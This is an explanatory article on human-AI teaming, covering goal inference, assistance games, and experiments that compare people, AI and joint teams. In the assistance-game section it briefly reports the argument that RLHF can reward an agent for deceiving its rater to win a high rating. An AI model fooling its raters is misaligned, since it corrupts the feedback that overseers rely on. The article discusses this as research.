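# Human-AI teaming: how AI agents work with people whose goals and abilities they must infer

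## What human-AI teaming is and the ideas needed to follow it

In human-AI teaming, one or more people and one or more AI systems work toward a shared goal, each depending on what the others do. Researchers have studied it in video games, flight simulators, medical diagnosis, search-and-rescue exercises and office work. The AI member is usually an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. The person usually knows the goal, has part of the knowledge needed to reach it and has the authority to decide. The agent has to work out much of this during the job.

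*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives a small example of human-AI teaming. In its computer game, a person chose a dish to cook, and an AI agent tried to help without being told which one. The game had eight recipes and two shelves holding three ingredients each. The person could open the shelf doors, fetch ingredients, pour them into a bowl, mix, heat and bake. The agent could do most of these things, but the researchers did not let it pour, because pouring is irreversible. It watched the person's moves, estimated which recipe the person was making, and then either helped or did nothing.

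Twelve computer science students cooked with two versions of this agent. The cautious version waited until one recipe looked far more likely than the rest, and it cut the number of actions the students had to take by 54%. The bolder version cut it by 64%. Both figures compare the students with a perfectly efficient cook working alone, so they probably understate how much the agent helped. But a wrong guess wasted only a few moves in this kitchen, so the bolder version risked less than it would in a real one, where a wrong guess might ruin the dinner.

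The chosen dish is a latent preference, meaning that the agent cannot observe it directly and can only infer it from what its partner says and does. The partner is the person, or sometimes a program standing in for a person, who shares the task with the agent. A wrong inference can be worse than no help at all. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game that researchers have adapted as a test. A player who dislikes onions picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained with partners who had no such tastes ignores this and puts onions in the pot. The mixed soup earns nothing because it matches no order.

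Asking the cook solves only part of the problem. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points out that people cannot fully articulate their preferences to an AI agent. An agent can therefore act against its user's wishes even if it has no goals of its own.

The agent must also infer its partner's expertise. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist. They share a goal, but none of them knows which of the others has first-aid training, has a phone or can run fast. Someone trained in first aid should examine the cyclist, unless one of the others turns out to be a doctor. In the kitchen, a person who fetches the flour first may be following a recipe or may be lost, and the agent cannot tell which from a single move. Even an agent that can see the whole environment needs repeated interactions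 to learn a partner's style and competence. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) builds this into its training method.

### The machine-learning terms

The basic terms are easy to learn from the simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). A state describes the task at one moment, including where the two cooks stand, what they are holding and how full each pot is. An action is a move available to a player. The six actions in this game are moving in each of four directions, doing nothing, and "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on what the player is facing.

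A reward is a number that measures success. In this kitchen, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and deliver it, and then both receive 20 points. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. The program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to a high total become more likely. During training, its partner may be a copy of itself (self-play) or a program that imitates human players, and this choice matters a good deal when a person later plays the second cook.

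People have policies as well, in the sense that what they do depends on the state and on what they want. This is what lets an agent infer a goal. The agent starts with a belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to its partner's possible goals or abilities, and updates it after every action it sees. Write b(g) for the current probability of goal g, and π(a | s, g) for the probability that a person with that goal takes action a in state s. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability:

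b_new(g) = b(g) · π(a | s, g) / Σ_h b(h) · π(a | s, h)

where the sum runs over every possible goal h. Suppose the dish is either tomato soup or onion soup and the agent begins at 50% for each. Suppose also that a cook making tomato soup reaches for a tomato 80% of the time, and a cook making onion soup only 10% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) After one tomato the belief in tomato soup is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%. After a second tomato, with the same probabilities, it is about 98%. The agent therefore needs a memory of what its partner has done, since the present state alone may not contain the evidence. It also needs roughly the right figures for how people act. If cooks making onion soup often move tomatoes out of the way, the same arithmetic produces a confident mistake.

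Many recent agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language-model agent connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a code editor, and the model chooses its next step based on what they return. Nobody has settled when a program becomes an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools.

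Developers commonly train these models further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. In its usual form, RLHF teaches the model what raters tended to like in a single answer, but not what this cook wants tonight.

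### What counts as a team

A kitchen timer is a tool because the cook decides when to set it and what to do when it rings. Under full automation, someone orders tomato soup and a machine makes it alone. Under supervision, which engineers call supervisory control, a head chef assigns jobs to machines and monitors them. In a team, the person and the machine both work on the dish, and each has to take account of what the other is doing.

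Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, base the distinction on interdependence, which they define as the relationships that two or more parties rely on to manage dependencies in a joint activity. A dependency is hard if the work can't go on without it, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. It is soft if the work could go on, but less well, as when someone tells a colleague that they are running late or that it has started to rain. In the experience of Johnson and colleagues, the handling of soft dependencies often separates great teams from good ones. They object to supervisory control because dividing a job into parts and handing them out tends to ignore how the parts depend on each other.

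Whether people team with an AI agent or use it in some other way depends on the user's role, and the same software can support several roles. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five, in order of increasing autonomy for the agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat the choice of role as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. Their running example is a request for research on the economic effects of generative AI. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on request. A collaborator divides the plan with the agent, which reports that it cannot get past a paywall, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. With a consultant, the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. Teaming covers mainly the collaborator and the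 consultant. The operator's agent is closer to a tool, and the approver and observer are closer to supervisors.

Researchers use the word "team" much more loosely in published experiments. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, examined 54 experimental studies from 53 papers. In one, a person and a face-recognition system decided whom to let into a building. In another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission. The AI advised in 32 of the studies and managed others in only two, and in 18 the person's job included accepting or rejecting the AI's recommendation. Hughes and Habli sorted the studies into five main types of team and doubt that findings about one type easily apply to another. Their doubt seems justified, because an experiment on whether people accept a machine's label for a photograph is little help in understanding how two cooks share a stove.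 The review covers only papers dated before April 2025 that call their subject human-AI teaming, so it misses much of the recent work on language-model agents.

People have long disagreed about whether a machine can be a teammate. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the dispute to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined the computer as a cooperative colleague and Douglas Engelbart imagined it as an extension of the human mind under human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman takes Engelbart's side today and wants "supertools" instead of teammates. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) notes that calling an AI a teammate does not establish that the pair will perform well. The word can still describe how the work is organised without implying that the AI is a person. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Working with Agentic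 'Teammates'*, a study of an agent that joined the chats, documents and code of more than 20 teams at a large technology company.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues also set out three now-classic requirements for an artificial team member. All three apply to the person as well as the machine.

Observability means that each member makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible to the others, and can read the signals they send back. Reading those signals is often the harder part for software. For *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals working with AI agents on problems from their own jobs. In one session, an architect asked the agent Claude for a floor plan, then rebuilt the walls in a separate design program, keeping the zoning and correcting the lobby and storage areas. People often make such changes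 outside the chat window, where the agent cannot see them, so it does not learn which parts of its work were wrong.

Predictability means a member's actions are regular enough for the others to rely on when they plan their own. A cook who knows the agent always washes used bowls can leave one in the sink. Current agents are often not this predictable. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misjudged when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go in carrying it out.

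Directability means that team members can steer one another with commands, suggestions or well-timed warnings. In the company that Qadri and colleagues studied, a team could tag any message or document to keep the agent away from it, and could limit whom the agent messaged privately. The researchers report a sense among the seventeen users interviewed that an agent should earn its freedom to act step by step. Some of the researchers had built the agent, though a separate group ran the interviews and the analysis. The study describes how people reacted but does not measure whether the teams worked better.

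Increasing these qualities does not always help. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as much of a problem as too little, and advise designers to aim for enough. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites evidence that transparency can make people more willing to accept an AI's advice whether or not the advice is correct.

### How the field developed

Research on human-agent teams drew on robotics and on studies of how people coordinate. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found 133 papers with real participants published between 2007 and 2024. Over the same years, computer scientists worked on the problem of inference. In 2007, Fern and colleagues published a first version of their model of an assistant, an agent whose goal is whatever its partner's goal is. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*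 (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) named the general problem a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which the assistant sees everything except what the person is trying to achieve. Also in 2010, Stone and colleagues challenged the field to build agents for ad hoc teamwork, which must cooperate with teammates they have never met and could not coordinate with in advance. Fern and colleagues combined the hidden-goal theory and the kitchen experiment in a longer journal article in 2014. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recast the hidden-goal problem as an assistance game, in which person and robot share one reward that only the person knows, so the person has a reason to teach. Carroll and colleagues introduced the Overcooked test in 2019. By 2026, language-model agents were filing bug reports, scheduling meetings and editing shared documents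 alongside office staff.

The newer agents are far more general than the kitchen assistant, but they still have trouble predicting how their partners will respond. Hayati and colleagues asked current models to predict whether a professional would adopt, modify or reject a piece of an agent's work. GPT-6 scored 51.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.1% on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 100%.

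Building such a partner raises three questions. Why should an agent work with a person when it could attempt the job alone? How can it infer what the person wants and knows while they work together? And how can researchers test a human-AI team when each person behaves differently?

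## Why an agent should work with a person instead of alone

The case for having an agent work with a person is that the person knows the goal, knows things about the task that the agent does not, has the authority to decide, and bears responsibility for the result. People also want control over their work, whether or not that control improves it. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) gives similar reasons for building agents that collaborate: people's latent preferences, their expertise and their need for control.

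Each premise can hold without the others. Someone booking a holiday knows what they enjoy but may know less than the agent about flights. A doctor may have to sign a diagnosis even if a program diagnoses more accurately. Some premises are also more likely than others to hold as AI improves, which we can test simply by imagining an agent that beats the person at every subtask. Most experiments have tested only whether a person and an AI together score higher than one of them alone.

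### Augmentation and synergy

Researchers need three scores to answer that: the person's alone, the AI's alone, and the score of both together. Augmentation means that the two together do better than the person alone. Synergy means that they do better than the better of the two alone. Written as differences:

augmentation = both − person alone

synergy = both − the higher of (person alone, AI alone)

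*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses both measures and describes an experiment in which they give different results. Participants looked for fake hotel reviews and classified photographs of birds. Those who worked with the AI saw its prediction for each case.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
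| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people at both tasks. People working with the AI also did better than the AI alone on the bird task, but they scored four points lower than it did on the review task.

The right baseline for a human-AI team depends on the alternatives. If the law or safety concerns rule out using the AI alone, the useful comparison is with the person alone. If the AI could do the whole job, a team that beats the person but not the AI is a poor choice. Many studies never measure the AI alone, so they can show augmentation (the team beats the person) but not synergy (the team beats both the person and the AI).

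### The objection that one of them should work alone

The main objection to human-AI teams is that anyone who can choose between a person and an AI should usually pick the better one and have it work alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put accuracy, speed and quality on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

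The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered the score by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. The objection gets stronger as AI improves, because there are more tasks where adding a person lowers the score, and the person's time also costs money.

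The results also differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between two types of task. On decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations scored 0.27 lower than the better of the human or the AI alone. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 higher. That gain came from only 34 comparisons, and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may have been no real gain.

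These experiments predate today's agents, and they tested a narrow kind of teamwork. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input before the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that companies would be wrong to give up on combining people and AI, partly because generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) lets people draft and revise with it.

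Newer evidence does not yet support that hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and pool experiments, including only those on generative AI. By October 2026 the collection held 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, as they had with earlier technology. The gap was 0.35, or 0.20 without eight outlying experiments.

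We still can't infer much about any particular job from the average, because the results varied enormously between experiments. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Because peer review takes time, many experiments used models well behind the current ones. Stronger models would probably increase the loss on tasks where the AI already outperforms people.

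In *AutoAnalysis*, teams in which the person and the AI handled different subtasks showed more augmentation and more synergy. This finding is exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The 2024 analysis found that explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference. But *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and concluded that explanations, together with feedback on whether an answer was right, may help by letting people learn.

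Creative work remains the most promising area, though the gains are modest. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 21 results and found that people with generative AI produced more creative ideas than people without it, with an effect size of 0.27. The lower end of the confidence interval was barely above zero. Because the comparison was with people working alone, it does not show whether there was synergy.

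Nearly all of this evidence concerns only the second premise, that the person knows something useful about the task. In a typical experiment, the researcher sets the goal and already knows the correct answers. A participant looking for fake reviews has no private wish for the AI to discover, no legal duty to sign the result and little reason to care who is in charge. The objection is therefore strong against keeping a person involved for their skill, but it does little to weaken the other three premises.

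### When only the person knows the goal

The experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closer to testing the first premise. They recruited 99 people with a practical need or relevant expertise to work with an agent on one of three tasks: planning a trip, writing the "related work" section of a research paper, or analysing a table of data. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The person and the agent could each edit the shared document and send messages at any time. Each task had 50 sessions.

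Users preferred the joint result to a fully autonomous agent's in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related-work sections. The advantage was largest for travel, where personal taste probably matters most. We would expect this from the first premise, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

The autonomous agent had only the opening request, without anything the person added later, so a longer request might have narrowed the gap. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for hearing more from the person than for sharing the work with them. Still, people did choose to share the work, and between 21% and 32% of their actions were direct changes to the document or other shared material. Most of the rest were messages to the agent. People stepped in most often on the related-work sections, where many had expert knowledge and firm views about how to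 organise the papers. They were also least satisfied with these sections, at 3.06 out of 5, because they often had to direct the agent step by step.

Collaboration could also make an agent less likely to finish its task. Shao and colleagues ran sessions in which a language model played the person and the team had at most 30 steps. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another 2024 model, the autonomous agent delivered a travel plan 99% of the time and the basic collaborative agent only 68%. A better collaborative agent, which first decided whether to act, send a message or wait, delivered a plan 94% of the time. Its finished plans scored 0.68 out of 1, against 0.58 for the autonomous agent's. In the sessions with real people, every team finished because the people made sure of it, but 65% of the sessions had communication failures, such as an agent that kept working without telling its partner what it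 was doing. Current models may do better.

### Process loss

When a team's members coordinate badly, they achieve less than their abilities allow. Psychologists call this shortfall process loss, a term from Ivan Steiner's 1972 work on groups. It explains how a team can get worse when someone useful joins.

Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026), in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for process loss in 1,482 simulated sessions. An AI agent answered 38 questions about archaeological data, either alone or with one or two collaborators played by language models. One collaborator had instructions to focus on the data analysis, and the other, the "researcher", on what the question meant and whether the evidence supported the answer. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

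| Team | Ordinary shared workspace | With shared memory and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | not tested |
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

In the ordinary workspace, the largest team exchanged the most messages and got the lowest score. On a question about the century in which copper had its first peak, the simulated data analyst asked for broader evidence, but nothing required the agent to act on the request. The agent answered the 9th century BCE, but the reference answer was the 35th.

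The support that helped had two parts. Before starting, the team wrote down who knew what, who was responsible for each piece of the work and what evidence the answer needed. It then chose which actions needed approval, and from whom. Neither part worked as well alone for the three-member team, which scored 0.69 with only the shared record and 0.64 with only approvals that the researchers had assigned in advance.

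The gain from this support, from 0.63 to 0.76, is fairly clear. The team's advantage over the agent working alone, 0.76 against 0.71, could easily be chance, because each figure has a standard error of 0.05. The team also sent three times as many messages to reach its result. Every participant ran on the same language model, so the collaborators differed from the agent mainly in what they were told to look for. The sessions are therefore better evidence of how much effort coordination takes than of the value of real expertise.

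Shao and colleagues had 20 travel planners and 20 data analysts try the same agent in two versions of a workspace. One version made the person and the agent take turns, and the other let either act at any time. In both groups, 70% preferred the version without turns.

### What happened in workplaces

Field experiments test more people on real work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) studied 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. Each spent a day developing a product idea for their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one person from research and development. Expert judges rated the proposals without knowing who had produced them.

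Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people working alone without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. A person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it, and adding a second person to someone who already had AI made almost no difference to the average score. The second person may have made more difference to the number of top proposals. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the best tenth, compared with about 6% from people working alone without AI. Individuals with AI showed no clear improvement on that measure.

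People seemed to keep some advantage over AI in choosing between ideas. Participants began with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. The participants with AI still ended up with better proposals because the AI had raised the quality of all five ideas.

The experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it shows augmentation but not whether there was synergy. This gap is serious because many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text, so the AI might have scored nearly as well alone.

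The same gap affects a larger experiment on advertising, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025). It placed 2,310 people in 1,834 teams of two. In 1,258 of the teams, the partner was an AI agent that could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as it could. According to a summary by United Nations University, people with an AI partner submitted 73% more advertisements each. Much of that difference comes from counting per person, since a team with one person made about as many advertisements as a team with two. Human judges rated the text from the human-AI teams higher and the images lower. When the researchers ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. An AI partner could thus replace a human one at this task, but the experiment could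 not show whether the remaining person was needed.

A trial at the grocery delivery company Instacart gives more direct evidence on what people know. Nearly 6,000 shoppers in about 160 stores took part, and a randomly selected group received AI directions to products while filling real orders, as Infobae reported in *La IA es más efectiva cuando complementa la experiencia humana* (2026). Productivity rose by 3.16% and refunds fell by 3.83%. Less experienced shoppers relied more on the directions but did not consistently do better. Experienced shoppers were better at combining the advice with their own judgement, especially on complicated orders and at busy times. One of the researchers works for Instacart's parent company, but the finding is plausible because an experienced shopper may know things about the store that the system does not.

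By late 2026, the coordination problem had moved from single teams to whole companies. *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), in the newsletter One Useful Thing, relays executives' accounts of groups of two or three people becoming ten to a hundred times more productive with AI while the rest of the company struggles to keep up. The newsletter's own team added Claude to its workplace chat, where it took orders from everyone, with confusing results, and nobody knew whether it was an assistant, a peer or a coordinator. These are anecdotes, and the productivity figures are impressions, but the confusion over roles looks a lot like process loss.

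### If the agent were better at everything

If an agent outperforms the person at every subtask, the second premise mostly fails, though two parts of it might survive. The person may still know things the agent doesn't, such as that a guest is allergic to nuts, but the agent could ask about those and then work alone. Economists would add that the person can still usefully do some of the work if the agent's time is scarce, just as a busy surgeon employs a secretary who types more slowly than the surgeon does. That argument weakens when running another copy of the agent costs less than coordinating with a person.

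The third premise still holds, because skill does not confer authority. A company can still require a named employee to approve a payment, and a court can hold that employee responsible. But this gives the person a reason only to approve the work, not to share in it, which makes them an approver instead of a collaborator in Feng and colleagues' scheme. Approval can also make the result worse. In the fake-review task, giving a less accurate person the final say lowered the team's accuracy by four points. An institution may accept such a loss for the sake of accountability, particularly where the person can catch rare but disastrous errors. If the agent is better at catching those too, accountability is the only remaining reason to require the person's approval.

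People may also want control even when they are no better at the task than the agent. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) argue in *Controllable Complementarity* that people may belong in some low-stakes teams simply because they want to take part, even where a team of only AI agents would score higher. To study this wish for control, they trained an agent with adjustable habits to play the cooking game Overcooked. In each training round, the agent received extra rewards or penalties of random size for putting onions in the pot, filling dishes and delivering soup. The agent could see these values, so it learned to behave differently under different settings. A human partner could then set each habit to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage". Participants found the agent more effective and more enjoyable to work with when they could control it this way, though their impressions may not match the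 team's score.

A related experiment suggests that people care about when they are in charge, as well as whether they are. Moran Lazar and colleagues asked 403 employees of the clothing company H&M for ideas on using shop space more sustainably. Those who began alone and brought in the AI afterwards felt more strongly that the idea was theirs, Market Business News reported in *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership*. People who felt that way also said they were more willing to promote the idea inside the company, though the researchers did not check whether they did. Ownership is not quite the same as control, and people don't want either in all their work. Many would happily give up any say in how an agent files their expenses, for example.

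The first premise is the strongest. An agent can be better than a person at every step of making soup and still not know which soup the person wants. It might learn to guess well from past orders and so need to ask less often, but a guess is right only if it matches what the person wants, so the evidence still has to come from them. How much contact this requires depends on how easily people can say what they want. If they could say it completely at the start, a skilled enough agent could do the rest alone. Usually they can't, so the agent has to keep learning about the goal while it works.

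## Assistance games: a shared goal that only the person knows

In an assistance game, the person and the assistant share a reward that only the person knows. This model makes the first premise precise enough that researchers can calculate when the assistant should act, wait or let the person overrule it.

In their earlier version, Fern and colleagues assumed that the person follows a fixed policy, good or bad, so the assistant can treat the person as part of its surroundings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the person a second player, who may behave differently because an assistant is watching.

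### The definition

In the symbols below, H stands for the human and R for the robot, which need not have a body.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of possible states s | where the food and the pans are |
| A_H, A_R | the actions open to the person and to the assistant | picking up an onion; fetching a pot |
| θ | the reward parameters, which only the person sees | soup or salad |
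| Θ | the set of values that θ could have | the whole menu |
| P | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | whether the pot ends up on the stove |
| r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | the reward that both players receive | points for the right dish |
| p(s₁, θ) | the probability of each starting state and each θ, which both players know | how often people want soup |
| γ | a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less | dinner sooner is better |

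The game starts with a randomly chosen state and value of θ. Only the person sees θ. At every step, both the person and the assistant see the state, choose an action and then see what the other did. Both receive the reward, but the assistant cannot see it accumulate, because that would reveal θ.

The person's policy, π_H, gives the probability of each of their actions, given θ and everything that has happened so far. The assistant's policy, π_R, depends only on what has happened so far. The joint expected return measures how good a pair of policies is:

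J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · r(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

The sum runs over the steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and E means the average over everything random, including the goal. The best pair of policies has the highest J.

The assistant always tries to get the person as much reward as possible, whatever θ turns out to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that infers someone's reward and then adopts it as its own. If a robot learns from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it should make coffee for them, not try to get some for itself.

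### A worked example: fetch now or keep watching

Suppose a cook is equally likely to want soup or salad. Soup needs a pot, salad needs a bowl, and the assistant can fetch one of them. The right vessel earns 10 points and the wrong one costs 6. A cook making soup picks up an onion with probability 0.8, and a cook making salad does so with probability 0.3. (The numbers are invented.)

The cook picks up an onion. By Bayes' rule, the probability of soup is now

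(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 8/11, or about 73%.

Fetching the pot at once is worth 10 × 8/11 − 6 × 3/11 = 62/11, or 5.64 points.

The assistant could watch one more action first. Assume that the same probabilities apply to that action as to the first one.

| The cook's next action | How likely | Belief in soup afterwards | Best choice | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up another onion | 66% | 88% | pot | 8.03 |
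| Does something else | 34% | 43% | bowl | 3.08 |

Watching first is worth an average of 70/11 (6.36) points, with each row weighted by its probability. That is 8/11 (0.73) more than acting now, so waiting is better only if the delay loses fewer points than that. The whole gain comes from the second row, where the assistant switches to the bowl. Watching would gain nothing if the assistant were going to fetch the pot whatever it saw. The same method gives the value of asking a question, with the answer replacing the cook's next action.

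### One player with hidden information

The example took the cook's habits as given. Whenever the person's policy is fixed in this way, the game reduces to a problem for a single player who lacks some information, a result that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit to Shah and colleagues (2020). The person's action becomes one more chance event, with a probability that depends on the state and on θ. If the assistant takes action a_R, the probability of the next state s′ is

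Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

where the sum runs over everything the person might do. The true situation is the pair (s, θ), but the assistant sees only s. Each action by the person is a clue to θ, which stays the same throughout. Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and they already have many methods for it. The assistant does not have to store the whole history, because the present state and its current belief about θ contain everything it needs.

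The problem can still be very hard, even when every action has a predictable result. Fern and colleagues proved that this case is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. But their proof uses unusual cases, in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that solving a POMDP still yields the best pair of policies when the person can adapt too. This assumes that the person and the assistant can agree on their policies before the person learns θ, which rarely happens in practice. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation required and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.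 Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained an assistant for a building game with more than 10^400 possible goals.

### How this differs from learning a reward first

In RLHF, the reward model usually learns from people's choices before the agent trains on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a simple special case of the assistance game in which the assistant also learns first and acts later. They proved that once the learning phase is over, the assistant should act on the average of the rewards it thinks possible. It can learn nothing more, so its degree of uncertainty doesn't change what it does. In the kitchen example, this assistant fetches the pot at once and scores 5.64 points, because it has no way to use a second clue.

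When an AI learns a person's goal while acting, it can be worth waiting, asking or choosing an action that is easy to undo. RLHF does not rule these out, since raters could reward a good question. But raters usually judge single answers, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this discourages the AI from asking questions.

They also argue that RLHF can reward deception, because an agent may earn a high rating by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ itself, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person. This advantage depends on the accuracy of the model used to train the assistant. The designer has to specify the possible goals, how common each one is and how people with each goal behave, and a mistake in any of these can do as much damage as a fooled rater.

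### When the person acts to teach

Someone who knows that an assistant is learning from them may choose a slightly worse action because it is more informative. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two staples. If they did so here, the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

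Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call this behaviour pedagogic. A pragmatic assistant expects it and interprets the person's actions accordingly, while a literal assistant assumes the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. In their simulated kitchen, the person wants soup but the robot starts by expecting salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad has spinach. On the second turn, the person waits. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and it switches to soup. The literal robot learns too little from the pause and never works out which dish the person wants.

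With four recipes, a pragmatic robot and a simulated person who tried to teach it cooked the right dish 97% of the time. A literal robot and a simulated person who ignored what the robot might learn succeeded 46% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller with real people, because the pragmatic robot had an exact model of how its simulated partner taught. When the simulated people made many more random mistakes, the success rates fell to 29% and 24%.

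An assistant can wrongly assume that a person is teaching, or fail to recognize that they are. In the onion example, a cook who is teaching might pick an onion 95% of the time for soup and only 5% of the time for salad. After one onion, a pragmatic assistant is 95% sure of soup. It has no reason to keep watching, since even a contrary clue would only bring it back to 50%. If the cook was not teaching, the assistant should have been only 73% sure, and it loses the 0.73 points that watching would have added, minus the penalty for the delay. If the cook is teaching but the assistant is literal, it is 73% sure when it could be 95% sure, so it may wait for a second clue it doesn't need and incur the delay penalty.

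Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. For any game with a shared reward, they proved this order, from best to worst:

1. teaching person, pragmatic assistant
2. teaching person, literal assistant
3. plain person, literal assistant
4. plain person, pragmatic assistant

The order follows from the definitions. A pragmatic assistant is the best match for a teaching person, so the first pair ranks above the second. Teaching does at least as well with a literal assistant as plain action does, and a literal assistant is the best match for a plain person. The literal assistant therefore has the better worst case. But the order doesn't show how much worse each mistake is than having the right assistant for that person, which in the kitchen depends on how much a delay matters.

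Milli and Dragan's test on human data is more persuasive. Sixty people had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned the points of a learner who would see their demonstration. Literal and pragmatic programs then inferred which colours were safe. The literal program did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the model of teaching better than the model of plain action. In simulations, this much variation between people cut the pragmatic program's accuracy to 90%, which explains only part of its poor result.

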